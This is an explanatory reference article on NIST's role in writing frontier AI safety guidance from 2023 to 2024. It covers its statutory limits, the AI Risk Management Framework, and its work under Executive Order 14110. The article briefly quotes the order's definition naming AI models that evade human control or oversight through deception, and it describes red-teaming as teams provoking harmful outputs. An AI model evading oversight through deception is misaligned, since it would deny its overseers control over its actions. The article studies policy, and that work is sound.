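# NIST as a writer of frontier AI safety standards, 2023 to 2024

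## What NIST is and what the law lets it do

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a measurement and standards laboratory in the US Department of Commerce. Congress set it up in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards, and it has had its present name since 1988. NIST has described itself as a "non-regulatory federal agency" whose mission is to promote American innovation and industrial competitiveness. In 2023 and 2024 it also wrote much of the federal government's guidance on the risks of artificial intelligence, including those of frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that were among the most capable at the time.

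The 2023 proposals to license, certify or test powerful AI systems all needed someone to write the standards. One was a Senate bill that the legislation database AGORA, in *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023* (2023), lists as combining certification with enforcement. NIST was the obvious candidate to write the standards, although it had almost no power to make a private company do anything.

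### Measurement, and who sets the limit

Much of NIST's work is making measurements that other people can rely on. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, gives several examples. Biologic drugs come from living cells, so batches vary slightly, and a manufacturer needs to know whether an odd reading comes from the drug or the instrument. NIST therefore produced NISTmAb, a stable reference molecule with well-understood properties, which drug makers run through their equipment as a check. NIST also has a three-storey, million-pound stack of steel disks that calibrates large force sensors used for rocket and aircraft engines. In computing, the handwritten digits in MNIST, for years a common benchmark for image-recognition programs, originally came from NIST.

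In each of these cases, NIST provides a means of measurement and someone else decides what result is good enough. A company can check its instruments against NISTmAb and still have a drug that the Food and Drug Administration refuses to approve. A safety standard for frontier models would need both a way to measure safety and a required level, and in 2023 AI had no settled way to measure it and no regulator to set the level.

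NIST also publishes guidance, which is advice on how organisations should operate. Its AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023, for example, sets out a general method for finding and handling the risks of AI systems.

### Guidelines, consensus standards and regulations

People use the word "standard" for nearly everything NIST works on, and the official definition is almost as broad. The Office of Management and Budget's *OMB Circular A-119* (2016), an instruction from the White House budget office to federal agencies, counts guidelines, terminology, test methods and management practices as standards. To judge how binding a document is, it is more useful to ask who agreed to the text and what happens to a company that ignores it.

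A NIST guideline is a recommendation that companies are not legally required to follow. NIST drafts it, usually takes public comments, and decides the final wording itself.

A committee writes a consensus standard, normally at a private standards body with industry taking part. Under the circular, such a body's process needs openness to interested parties, a balance of interests with none dominating, due process, a route of appeal, and consensus, which means "general agreement, but not necessarily unanimity". The standard is also voluntary, at least when it is published.

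A regulation is a rule that an agency issues under authority from Congress, and a company that breaks it faces legal consequences. The categories can overlap, because a regulator can make a consensus standard or a guideline part of a regulation by naming it, which lawyers call incorporation by reference. A voluntary text can then become binding without any changes, provided its wording was already suitable for a regulation.

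### The statutes

NIST's general powers come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology Act. The U.S. Code's *Establishment, functions, and activities* (2024) lists its many functions in mild terms. NIST is "to assist industry in the development of measurements, measurement methods, and basic measurement technology", "to advise government and industry on scientific and technical problems", and "to cooperate" with other agencies, states, companies and foreign governments in establishing codes, specifications and voluntary consensus standards. It may certify only measuring apparatus, measurement standards and reference materials. The catch-all at the end of the list covers only activities "similar to" those already listed.

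This Act allows for some rules, since the chapter on NIST in the U.S. Code has a section headed "Regulations". But a rule that carries out the Act has to serve one of NIST's functions, and these don't include policing what private companies build or sell. This limit fits the purposes at the start of the chapter, which show that Congress wanted NIST to make American industry more competitive and to assist private initiatives in advanced technology.

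The *National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995* (U.S. Congress, 1995) says that all federal agencies "shall use technical standards that are developed or adopted by voluntary consensus standards bodies". An agency may depart from this where compliance would be "inconsistent with applicable law or otherwise impractical", but its head must then send the Office of Management and Budget an explanation. These explanations go through NIST, which keeps a record of them. Circular A-119 sets out how agencies should apply the Act. They should avoid the "government-unique standard", which the government develops for its own regulations, purchases or programmes.

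If NIST staff had drafted a pass mark for frontier models and a regulator had then imposed it, the result would have looked much like a government-unique standard. The Office of Management and Budget lets agencies use such standards where no consensus standard exists or where the existing one would work less well. In 2023 the standards bodies had produced little or nothing on testing AI models for dangerous capabilities, so the exception would probably have applied. Still, the law prefers standards written by private committees, which is awkward for frontier AI. The few companies that know most about testing such models are the ones the standard would bind, and it is hard to assemble a committee from them without a dominant interest.

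Congress turned to AI itself in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021. Its section on NIST, now in the U.S. Code under the heading "Standards for artificial intelligence", gave the agency two years to work on "a voluntary risk management framework for trustworthy artificial intelligence systems". Congress also said what should go into it:

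- guidelines, best practices and procedures for developing trustworthy systems, assessing them and reducing their risks
- common definitions of properties such as safety, robustness and explainability
- case studies of the framework in use
- existing consensus standards and industry best practices, with alignment to international standards where appropriate

The list does not include a pass mark. The framework also may not "prescribe or otherwise require the use of specific" technology products or services. The same section says that NIST "may" support auditing mechanisms and benchmarks for safety assurance, and a 2022 amendment lets it set up testbeds to study how AI systems fail or succumb to attack. The statute therefore requires NIST to develop the voluntary framework and makes work on measuring safety optional.

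The bar on requiring specific products would not have stopped NIST from recommending a limit on how often a model may give usable help with a weapon, because such a limit names no product. When Congress asked NIST to work on cyber risks to critical infrastructure, it barred federal, state, tribal and local agencies from using the information companies share with NIST for that work to regulate anyone, as the U.S. Code shows. The AI section has no such clause, so that section does not stop other authorities from building on NIST's framework or on what developers tell NIST.

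The preference for voluntary methods has lasted. The first title of a U.S. Senate bill, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, again has a heading that begins with the word "Voluntary".

### What NIST cannot do to an AI developer

Under these statutes, NIST cannot issue rules that private AI developers must obey. It cannot demand access to a model before or after release, inspect a developer's offices, records or computers, or fine anyone for refusing.

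Developers give NIST only what they agree to give. The government set up an AI Safety Institute at NIST after the president's executive order on AI of October 2023. The institute has since changed its name twice and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its legal basis is much the same. In its description of CAISSI, NIST lists "voluntary agreements" with developers and help for industry in developing "voluntary standards".

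Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 brought the intelligence agencies into the testing of frontier models, but it did not require developers to take part. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the government asks participating developers for access to certain models for up to 30 days before their first release to selected partners. The director of the National Security Agency, not NIST, decides which models are covered. The detailed framework is also voluntary. CBS News reported in September that the White House had finalised it in August without publishing it (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

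Regulators and legislatures can give force to NIST guidance that nobody is required to follow. When the AI framework came out, the law firm Morrison Foerster observed that NIST publications often become standard industry practice and that regulators may measure a company against them in an inquiry. In *Incentives or Obligations?*, Fryc describes state legislatures that point AI developers towards NIST's framework or its international counterparts.

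### The exception: federal information processing standards

One family of NIST documents, the federal information processing standards (FIPS), is binding. These standards govern computer systems in the federal government, mainly their security. FIPS 200 sets minimum security requirements, and NIST's *Announcing Approval of FIPS 200* calls its use "compulsory and binding on federal agencies".

Even here, NIST does not make standards binding on its own. Its *Procedures for Developing FIPS (Federal Information Processing Standards) Publications* describes the usual process. NIST starts work when a statute requires it, or when the government has a compelling need in cybersecurity and no acceptable consensus standard exists. It announces the plan in the Federal Register, the government's gazette, and typically takes comments for 30 to 90 days, often in more than one round. It then sends the finished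 text to the Secretary of Commerce, with recommendations under the U.S. Code on how far to make it "compulsory and binding". The Secretary has six months to decide, under a separate provision of the Code, and the President may disapprove or change the decision.

Not every FIPS is mandatory, but agencies cannot waive those that are, according to NIST's *Compliance FAQs*. Private companies may choose whether to use the standards.

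These standards bind federal agencies and can also apply to their contractors. The statute defines a federal information system as one that an agency uses or operates, or that a contractor or other organisation operates on an agency's behalf. An AI company that runs a system for a federal department can therefore come under a FIPS for that system, but not for the model it sells to everyone else. National security systems are excluded and have their own rules. The purpose of the power is to make government computing secure and efficient. A FIPS could specify how a contractor must protect the computers on which a model runs for an agency, but it would be poorly suited to deciding whether the model was safe to release to the public.

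### The models at issue

"Frontier model" is a loose term whose meaning shifts as the technology advances. A model at the frontier in 2023 is far behind it in 2026. Executive Order 14409 uses the term "covered frontier models", but the Federation of American Scientists notes that the order contains no public definition of them, and the threshold for qualifying is classified.

The 2023 order, Executive Order 14110, used a different term and did define it. A "dual-use foundation model", in the text that the Federal Register printed as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), is an AI model with the following features. Its developer trained it on broad data, generally by self-supervision, a method in which the model learns by predicting parts of the data without human labels. It has at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers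 inside it. It is useful across a wide range of contexts. And it performs at a high level, or someone could easily modify it to do so, on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety. The order names three dangers as examples:

- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, synthesise, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
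- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities automatically
- allowing a model to evade human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation

A model meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards meant to block dangerous uses. This makes sense because users may find ways around the safeguards, but it means someone has to find out what the model could do without them. The definition gives no method for doing so, and no numerical threshold for a "serious risk" or a "high level" of performance.

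The order's main testing method was red-teaming, which it defined as structured testing that looks for weaknesses in an AI system, often under controlled conditions and with the developer taking part. In practice, a team acts as an adversary and tries to get harmful or discriminatory outputs, provoke unintended behaviour, or misuse the system. The definition doesn't specify how long the team should try, what skills and tools it should have, or how much it may find before the model is judged to have failed.

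### Five questions for a standard that could bind

Gaps like these decide whether a law can use a document. Call a standard bindable if a law, a regulator or a contract could require it and an assessor could then decide whether a company had met it. A car-safety rule makes a convenient example. Imagine a simple crash-test requirement:

| Question | Answer in the crash-test rule |
|---|---|
| Whom does it cover? | Makers of new passenger cars below a stated weight |
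| What must they do? | Crash a car into a rigid barrier at a stated speed, with a dummy in the driver's seat |
| What result is enough? | The force on the dummy's chest stays below a stated figure |
| How does the check work? | Calibrated sensors of a stated type record the force, by a stated procedure |
| Who checks? | A laboratory that an accreditation body has found competent |

By contrast, "manufacturers should take appropriate steps to manage the risk of injury" is sensible advice, but two honest inspectors could look at the same car and disagree about whether the maker had followed it.

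The five questions are an unofficial test devised for this reference, but they follow ordinary practice in conformity assessment, which the Office of Management and Budget defines as showing that a product, process, system, person or body fulfils "specified requirements". Under the office's circular, agencies should consider whether a standard's language is clear, whether it has too much or too little detail, and whether they could enforce compliance. They should also prefer performance criteria to design criteria where feasible.

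Each of NIST's binding standards, the Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS), has an applicability section that states whom it covers. NIST uses "shall" for requirements, "should" for recommendations and "may" for permissible actions. A vendor can call its encryption product "compliant" if it believes the product meets the relevant standard, FIPS 140-3. It can call the product "validated" only after an independent accredited laboratory has tested it and a government programme has verified the laboratory's work.

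A supplier's own declaration has some value, and the circular counts it as one of several forms of conformity assessment. The last question is only whether the text, or the law that adopts it, names somebody. But who is named affects how far outsiders will trust the answer. The Federation of American Scientists criticises the 2026 order for letting the director of the National Security Agency both set the threshold for a covered model and decide which models cross it, with no outside check.

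NIST is better placed to answer some of the five questions than others. What to do and how to check it are largely matters of measurement, and the circular says that mainly empirical test methods ordinarily need less scrutiny from a regulator than standards with less objective content. Deciding whom to cover and what result is enough means deciding which companies should carry the cost and how much danger the public should bear, and elected legislators or the regulators they empower usually make those choices. A NIST text that fails the test on its own could therefore still supply half of a binding rule if a legislature filled in the rest.

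The test is stricter than what courts require. Courts often enforce vague duties such as "reasonable care", and a judge may treat a loose guideline as evidence of what a careful company would have done. To pass the test, a standard must be one that an assessor can apply before anyone is harmed. A standard can pass and still be a bad one. For example, a rule that every frontier developer keep a written safety plan, and that an outside auditor confirm the plan exists, would pass on all five questions, but a developer could comply with a worthless plan.

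## The AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023

On 26 January 2023 NIST published the AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 (AI RMF), the voluntary framework that Congress had ordered two years earlier. NIST wrote it for any organisation that designs, develops, deploys or uses AI, so the same text applies to a hospital buying scheduling software and a company training a frontier model.

### Eighteen months of drafting

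NIST began work on the framework in July 2021 with a request for information in the Federal Register. *AI RMF Development* (2021), a web page NIST updated during the project, lists the later steps. NIST held a workshop in October 2021 and published a concept paper that December. It released a first draft and held a second workshop in March 2022, then brought a second draft to a third workshop that October. NIST says more than 800 people joined the first day of one workshop. By the end, it had received about 400 sets of formal comments on the drafts from more than 240 organisations.

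Some comments matched later changes that matter for safety. In UC Berkeley's *Response to NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft and Initial Playbook* (2022), five researchers objected to the phrase "Deployed product is demonstrated to be safe" because a company could take it to mean that testing can wait until after deployment. They proposed "the product to be deployed", and the final text has "the AI system to be deployed". They also wanted companies to measure all the risks they had identified, whereas the draft covered only the most significant ones. NIST compromised by having companies start with the most significant risks in the final text.

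The framework was poorly timed to address frontier models. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2023) pointed out that NIST began work on it well before generative AI was making headlines. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a month after NIST's last workshop on the framework. The final text barely mentions generative AI and does not mention weapons.

### Functions, characteristics and profiles

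NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be. It then gives seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system:

- it does its intended job correctly and consistently, which NIST calls being "valid and reliable"
- it is safe
- it withstands attacks and recovers from failures
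- people can find out how its makers built it and who answers for it
- people can understand how it works and what its outputs mean
- it protects privacy
- its makers keep harmful bias in check

NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the other characteristics of trustworthy AI. The characteristics can conflict, for example when a more interpretable system gives away more private data. NIST writes that measurement can reveal such a conflict but cannot settle it. NIST's definition of "safe", taken from an international standard, is that a system should not endanger life, health, property or the environment "under defined conditions", so somebody has to define those conditions.

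The second half of the document, the "Core", sets out four functions. Each has categories, which are broad outcomes, and each category has narrower subcategories.

| Function | What the organisation does | Categories | Subcategories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Sets policies, responsibilities and a culture of managing risk | 6 | 19 |
| Map | Works out what the system is for, who will use it and what could go wrong | 5 | 18 |
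| Measure | Chooses metrics, tests the system and tracks its risks | 4 | 22 |
| Manage | Decides whether to proceed, which risks to treat and how | 4 | 13 |
| Total | | 19 | 72 |

The Govern function applies throughout the process. NIST expects most users to start with it, continue to Map and then to Measure or Manage, and repeat the cycle as the system changes.

The subcategories describe outcomes as if already achieved. MAP 1.5, for example, reads in full: "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented." The word "shall", which marks a requirement in NIST's binding standards, appears only once in the 72 subcategories, in an example of a requirement a company might set for its own system. Users may choose among the subcategories, and NIST warns that the actions are not a checklist. A companion Playbook suggests ways to achieve each outcome, and NIST invites organisations to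 borrow "as many – or as few" of these suggestions as suit them.

A profile adapts the Core to a particular purpose. A use-case profile might cover hiring, for example. A company can write one profile of its current practice and another of its target, compare them, and plan how to close the gap. Cross-sectoral profiles cover technologies that many industries share, and NIST gives large language models as an example. NIST does not prescribe a template for any of these profiles.

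### Who decides what is unacceptable

Risk tolerance is an organisation's readiness to bear risk in pursuit of its objectives. The framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance". It leaves the choice of metrics, and of "the precise threshold values for those metrics", to human judgement. Organisations should follow any tolerance that a law, a regulator or their industry has already set. Where there is none, they "should define reasonable risk tolerance" themselves.

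In January 2023 there were almost no guidelines for frontier models, so each developer set its own risk tolerance. The word "reasonable" rules out some tolerances, since a company that accepted every risk, however large, would be hard to defend, but NIST gives no way to tell a reasonable tolerance from an unreasonable one.

One passage seems to go further, in strong language for a voluntary document. NIST writes that where a system presents "unacceptable negative risk levels", development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner until risks can be sufficiently managed". Its examples are cases where significant negative impacts are imminent, severe harms are occurring, or catastrophic risks are present.

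NIST changed the wording late in the drafting. The second draft, as UC Berkeley quoted it, advised stopping in "some cases" of "the highest risk" until the risks had been "mitigated". Dropping "some" made the advice firmer, but the other two changes loosened it. Changing "the highest risk" to "unacceptable" risk means someone must decide which risks are acceptable. Changing "mitigated" to "managed" weakens the condition for resuming, because elsewhere the framework includes accepting a risk among the ways of managing it. The Berkeley researchers had urged NIST to keep the passage, and they noted that an older NIST guide to risk assessment already had criteria for rating an impact as catastrophic. NIST did not bring those criteria into the framework.

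The passage is also in the introductory half of the document, and none of the 72 subcategories repeats it. The nearest equivalents in the Core depend on the organisation's own risk tolerance. In *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American privacy group, likewise reads the advice on mapping risks to mean that a company should stop deploying a system that exceeds the company's own maximum risk tolerance. Under that reading, a developer that sets its maximum high enough will never have to stop.

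### Two developers and one model

Two hypothetical frontier developers, Alder and Birch, each have a copy of the same model and hope to release it. Both want to know whether it would help an amateur make a biological weapon. They run the same experiment, in which volunteers without laboratory training attempt harmless tasks that stand in for steps in making a weapon. The success rate is 10 percent without the model and 25 percent with it. The difference of 15 percentage points is the "uplift".

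Alder has decided to withhold any model with an uplift above 5 points. Birch's limit is 30 points. The relevant subcategories apply to both.

GOVERN 1.3 covers procedures for deciding how much risk management a system needs, given the organisation's risk tolerance. Both companies have a written procedure that requires more testing for more dangerous capabilities.

**GOVERN 2.3** makes executives responsible for decisions about risk. Each chief executive signs the release decision.

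The companies differ on **MAP 1.5**. Alder documents a tolerance of 5 points and Birch a tolerance of 30, and both have done what the subcategory describes. The Playbook, as reproduced on the website myctrl.tools, advises keeping decisions to go ahead independent of stakeholders' financial and reputational interests. If Birch chose 30 because a competitor was about to launch, it ignored that advice, but the advice is voluntary too.

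Under MAP 5.1, the two companies identify and document the likelihood and size of each impact. Both write that an attack is improbable but could kill a great many people. Because they have few past cases to count, their estimates of the likelihood are largely guesswork and could differ widely even if neither company made an error of method.

MEASURE 1.1 covers choosing metrics and recording what the company cannot measure. Both choose the uplift experiment and note that an afternoon of harmless tasks is a poor guide to what a determined group could do in a year.

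MEASURE 1.3 calls for review by internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system "and/or" independent assessors. A company can therefore meet it by using employees from another team, without hiring an outside laboratory.

**MEASURE 2.6** is the closest the framework comes to a pass mark. It calls for the company to demonstrate that the system is safe, that it can fail safely, and that its remaining risk "does not exceed the risk tolerance". A 15-point uplift exceeds Alder's tolerance but is well within Birch's.

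**MANAGE 1.1** is a determination of whether to proceed. Alder determines that it should not, and Birch that it should.

**MANAGE 1.3** lists mitigating, transferring, avoiding and accepting as possible responses to a serious risk. Alder avoids the risk and Birch accepts it.

**MANAGE 1.4** has the company document the remaining risks to the organisations that acquire the system and to its end users. Birch does this in a note to its customers. Most people a pathogen would infect are neither customers nor users, so this subcategory doesn't cover them, although MAP 5.1 covers impacts on them.

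Alder keeps the model back, Birch releases it, and each can say that it followed the framework.

A critic could dispute Birch's claim because MEASURE 2.6 also calls for a demonstration that the system is safe, and a model that lets 15 more amateurs in every 100 succeed does not sound safe. The critic could add that Birch should have stopped because a catastrophic risk is present. Birch would reply that it showed the model to be safe under the conditions it had defined, and that an improbable attack is not a "present" risk. The framework's text does not settle who is right. If Birch lost the argument, it could still leave out MEASURE 2.6, because it is free to select subcategories.

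Birch would still have benefited from the exercise, and the public might too. The company now has a written threshold, a named executive who approved it and a record of the test. The Playbook's suggested actions for *Manage*, the last function, include documenting how the organisation settled its tolerance and which risks it accepted. Those documents would be valuable to a court or an inquiry after a disaster, but Birch might never release them before then, because none of the ten subcategories involves publishing the threshold.

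The example assumes that the two companies measure uplift in the same way, which favors the framework. NIST had no settled method to give them in 2023. Nearly four years later, on 24 November 2026, it was still asking for public comment on a draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where "SI" stands for "super intelligence".

### The five questions

Here is how the framework answers the five questions for a standard that could bind:

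| Question | Answer in the AI RMF |
|---|---|
| Whom does it cover? | Any organisation that designs, develops, deploys or uses AI and chooses to take part |
| What must they do? | Pursue as many of the 72 outcomes as they see fit, in almost any order |
| What result is enough? | A remaining risk within the organisation's own tolerance |
| How does the check work? | By metrics and methods that the organisation selects and documents |
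| Who checks? | Employees outside the front-line team, independent assessors, or both |

A legislature could fix the first and last answers with one sentence each, listing the companies covered and naming an auditor. The middle three are harder to fix because the framework leaves those questions to the company. If a law only required frontier developers to follow the AI RMF, an inspector at Birch could check that the company had documented a tolerance and that the test result fell below it, and Birch would pass.

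The framework does not specify what to test or how to test it, although both are closer to NIST's usual work than setting the limit. NIST explains in the text that people in the field did not agree on robust, verifiable ways of measuring AI risk. It also warns that companies can game a measure or oversimplify it until it no longer captures what matters. These are fair reasons for not publishing a bad test, but without one, even a willing regulator in January 2023 could have taken very little from the AI RMF to use as a rule for frontier models.

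### Is it too general?

One can object that the framework is too general to constrain a frontier developer, and NIST concedes much of this. It writes that while questions about setting risk tolerances remain unresolved, there may be contexts in which a risk management framework is "not yet readily applicable". It says that using the framework will not by itself give an organisation the right incentives or accountability. It also leaves for future work whether the framework makes AI systems more trustworthy.

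The first defence of the framework is that Congress asked for a voluntary one. From the start, NIST also wanted it to suit any AI technology and any legal regime, and to list outcomes instead of setting uniform requirements. A limit on biological uplift might matter to Alder, but it is no use to a bank that wants to know whether its lending model discriminates. Companies also risk little by adopting a framework they can hardly breach, which probably made it easier for them to sign up.

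This explains the Core better than it explains why NIST published nothing stricter alongside it. NIST had designed profiles to apply the general framework to specific uses, and had named large language models as a possible subject. It could have kept the 72 subcategories as they were and written a demanding profile for the few companies at the frontier. The statute allowed this, but in January 2023 NIST had no agreed test on which to base a numerical threshold. It published its profile for generative AI 18 months later.

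There is more evidence of the framework's reach than of its use. On the day of publication, NIST released statements from organisations that had committed to "use or promote" the framework, though promoting a document requires little. By January 2025, the framework had been translated into Japanese and Arabic, and the State Department had published a risk management profile on AI and human rights for governments, companies and civil society (NIST, 2025). NIST also keeps a page of examples from organisations that use the framework or build on it. None of this establishes how many frontier developers follow the framework, or whether any has ever held back a model because of it. The claim that flexibility won adoption is plausible, but there was no stricter version of the framework to test it against.

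### The revision

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to revise the framework. According to NIST's website for the framework, the revision is to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change.

The words "misinformation" and "climate change" do not appear in the 2023 text, although MEASURE 2.12 covers the environmental impact of training and running models. The text covers diversity more extensively. GOVERN 3 is about diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in the workforce, and MAP 1.2 calls for demographic diversity among the people who assess a system's context. Removing all of this would change nothing for Alder and Birch, because none of it bears on risk tolerance, thresholds or when to stop.

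In August 2026, NIST's website still described the revised version as in progress, and the sentence about not prescribing risk tolerance was still online. NIST plans to update the Playbook after the framework.

NIST has meanwhile kept developing profiles that apply the framework to particular fields. A draft profile on AI and cybersecurity, which NIST scheduled for discussion at a workshop in January 2026, draws on both the AI RMF and its older Cybersecurity Framework, according to the National Law Review. On 7 April 2026 NIST released a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure, meaning services such as power and water. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, the project's main web page, describes the planned profile as a guide to practices for operators "to consider" when they use AI. The profile is meant for companies that run infrastructure rather than those that train AI models.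 When NIST published the framework in 2023, it expected to hold a formal review by 2028, with input from people who work on AI.

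## The tasks in Executive Order 14110 and what NIST delivered

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, nine months after NIST published the AI RMF. Section 4.1(a) required the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST's director, to produce guidelines on AI safety and security within 270 days, by 26 July 2024. NIST had spent about 18 months on the AI RMF, and the order gave it half that time to write several documents.

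### The wording of section 4.1(a)

Clause (i) required guidelines and best practices for developing and deploying AI systems, "with the aim of promoting consensus industry standards". NIST would write the guidelines, and standards committees could later turn them into standards. The clause named three pieces of work:

- a companion to the AI RMF for generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images and other content
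- a companion to NIST's Secure Software Development Framework, an existing set of practices for writing software with fewer security holes, to cover generative AI and dual-use foundation models
- an initiative to create guidance and benchmarks for evaluating and auditing what AI can do, with a focus on harmful capabilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity

Clause (ii) required guidelines to enable AI developers, especially those building dual-use foundation models, to carry out red-teaming. This work had to include guidelines on assessing and managing the safety of such models. NIST also had to coordinate with the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation to help provide testbeds and other testing environments.

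The order required NIST to develop the two companions, but for benchmarks NIST only had to launch an initiative, which it could do by the deadline without completing any benchmarks. The red-teaming guidelines were meant to "enable" developers to run tests, but did not oblige them to run any. Section 4.1(a) placed duties only on officials, though another section of the order made some developers report their red-teaming results to the government.

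The red-teaming clause excluded AI used as a component of a national security system, such as a military command network. The exclusion depended on the model's use, so NIST's guidelines could cover a frontier model that a company sold to the public, but not the same model inside a weapons system.

The order assigned some of the tests most relevant to catastrophic risk to the Department of Energy. Section 4.1(b) gave the Secretary of Energy 270 days to plan tools for evaluating whether AI could generate nuclear, biological or chemical threats, among others. This was a sensible choice because the department runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, but it meant that NIST would write the general guidelines without building many of the tests they would need.

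### From questions to drafts

On 21 December, 52 days after the order, NIST (2023) published a request for information with questions grouped by the order's clauses. The questions on red-teaming were basic, and NIST could hardly write a test procedure without answers to them. It asked what kinds of risk red-teaming can find, in what sequence a team should work, what mix of skills the team needs and whether small organisations could afford red-teaming. It also asked whether a team should test the model, the system built around it or a particular deployment.

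NIST planned to publish the responses and refused any that came with a request for confidentiality, which limited what it could learn. For example, a developer that had found a way to get weapons advice out of its own model could not safely describe the method in a public comment.

Comments closed on 2 February 2024. Business groups had asked for at least 60 more days in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Coalition Multi Trade NIST Extension Request* (2024), but NIST's announcement still gives the original date. The extension would have left NIST less than four weeks between the last comments and the release of its drafts.

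On 29 April, NIST (2024) released four drafts and launched NIST GenAI, a programme for evaluating generative AI. Two of the drafts were the companions from section 4.1(a). The other two, a plan for international work on AI standards and a report on ways to label and detect AI-generated content, came from elsewhere in the order. In Tech Policy Press' *NIST Unveils Draft Guidance Reports Following Biden's AI Executive Order* (2024), one commentator described the drafts as incremental additions that would give people a shared vocabulary but were not meant to be comprehensive.

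NIST (2024) took comments on the drafts until 2 June. That left 54 days to read them, revise the texts and get them approved.

### What was ready on 26 July 2024

NIST released five products on the day of the deadline. According to NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces New Guidance, Tools*, they were three final documents, one draft and a software package. The report on AI-generated content followed in November, as NIST's *Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* records. This is where each task stood when the order ended in January 2025:

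| Task | Document or tool | Date of release | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI companion, 4.1(a)(i)(A) | Generative AI profile (AI 600-1) | Draft 29 April 2024, final 26 July 2024 | Final |
| Secure software companion, 4.1(a)(i)(B) | SP 800-218A | Draft 29 April 2024, final 26 July 2024 | Final |
| Initiative on benchmarks for harmful capabilities, 4.1(a)(i)(C) | NIST GenAI and ARIA, two evaluation programmes | Launched 29 April and 28 May 2024 | Only begun |
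| Red-teaming guidelines, 4.1(a)(ii) | No separate document | None | Only begun |
| Guidelines on the safety of dual-use foundation models, 4.1(a)(ii)(A) | Misuse guideline (AI 800-1) | First draft 26 July 2024 | Draft |
| Testing environments, 4.1(a)(ii)(B) | Dioptra 1.0.0, a software package | 26 July 2024 | Software released, wider work only begun |
| Global standards plan, 11(b) | AI 100-5 | Draft 29 April 2024, final 26 July 2024 | Final |
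| Report on AI-generated content, 4.5(a) | AI 100-4 | Draft 29 April 2024, final 20 November 2024 | Final |

NIST had made the least progress on red-teaming. It wrote on an early version of its web page about the testing tasks that it "will develop" guidelines for evaluation and red-teaming. After the July releases, NIST changed this to "is developing" and pointed to the draft misuse guideline, which advises developers on preventing deliberate harmful use of their models. It still had no finished red-teaming procedure for frontier developers to follow.

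NIST could fairly say it had met the deadline, since it had released or started something under nearly every heading, but it had not completed a consensus standard. NIST's *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024) treats guidelines as groundwork that a standards committee might later build on.

None of the outputs was mandatory for private companies. *NIST Issues AI Risk-Management Guidance* (2024), from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, said the July documents were not legally binding but warned that companies departing from them could face liability or insurance risks. *US National Institute of Standards and Technology issues draft guidance* (Milner, Brennan and colleagues, 2024), published when the drafts came out, had noted that such guidance can end up in contract terms.

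### The secure software profile

*Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024), the secure software companion, is the most concrete of the final documents. It mainly addresses attackers who steal a model or tamper with it during development. A model's behaviour depends on its training data and its weights, the numbers it learns in training, as well as on its code. An attacker who slips false examples into the data can therefore change what the model does without touching the code.

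The profile lists tasks, ranks each as high, medium or low priority, and adds advice specific to AI. One high-priority task, which was not in the original software framework, is to protect a model's weights from unauthorised access and changes. Booth and colleagues recommend measures proportionate to the risk, such as encryption, digital signatures, approval by more than one person, and computers with no connection to other networks. They also suggest that developers consider "preventing all human access to model weights".

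An inspector can check whether a company encrypts its model weights far more easily than whether its risk tolerance is reasonable. But the profile would need revision before a law could require companies to follow it. Booth and colleagues write that it is "not a checklist" and expect organisations to adapt or omit items. Each developer also decides which measures are proportionate to the risk.

The profile covers only cybersecurity, and it leaves out the deployment and operation of AI systems. Birch, the hypothetical developer with the high risk tolerance, could follow every recommendation and still release a model that helps amateurs with a biological weapon. Following the recommendations would protect the model's weights but would not reduce that help.

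Booth and colleagues describe how a buyer of an AI system can sign a binding agreement with the supplier that sets out who is responsible for each practice and how each party will attest that it has kept to the agreement. The profile itself doesn't specify either of these terms.

### The plan for global standards

NIST wrote the global standards plan for everyone who takes part in standards work, including companies, universities and foreign governments. The plan describes the federal government as one participant among many in a system led by the private sector. More than 65 responses to the December request dealt with AI standards, and NIST received 57 comments on the draft.

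The plan sorts topics by how ready they are for standards:

- **Urgent and ready:** terminology, methods and metrics for testing, risk management, security and privacy, plans for responding to incidents, and training-data practices, among others
- **Needed, but not yet mature:** datasets for testing, ways to assess whether a company conforms to other standards, and the energy use of AI models
- **Needed, but lacking foundations:** techniques for explaining how a model reaches its outputs, and ways of dividing work between people and AI

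The label "ready" overstates the position of the first group, since NIST adds that parts of some topics in it need more study. Greenberg Traurig quoted NIST's statement that "more work is needed on most or all sub-topics". The middle group matters most for a standard that could become binding, because an assessor needs test data and a method of assessing conformity to decide whether a developer has passed. In July 2024, NIST considered neither mature.

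NIST warned that a standard written before the science is ready may be "unhelpful, counterproductive, or even technically incoherent". The warning applies more to a pass mark for biological uplift than to requirements that need little new science, such as keeping records of tests or letting an outsider repeat them. The drawback of waiting is that developers release new models whether or not the science is ready.

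### Dioptra and NIST GenAI

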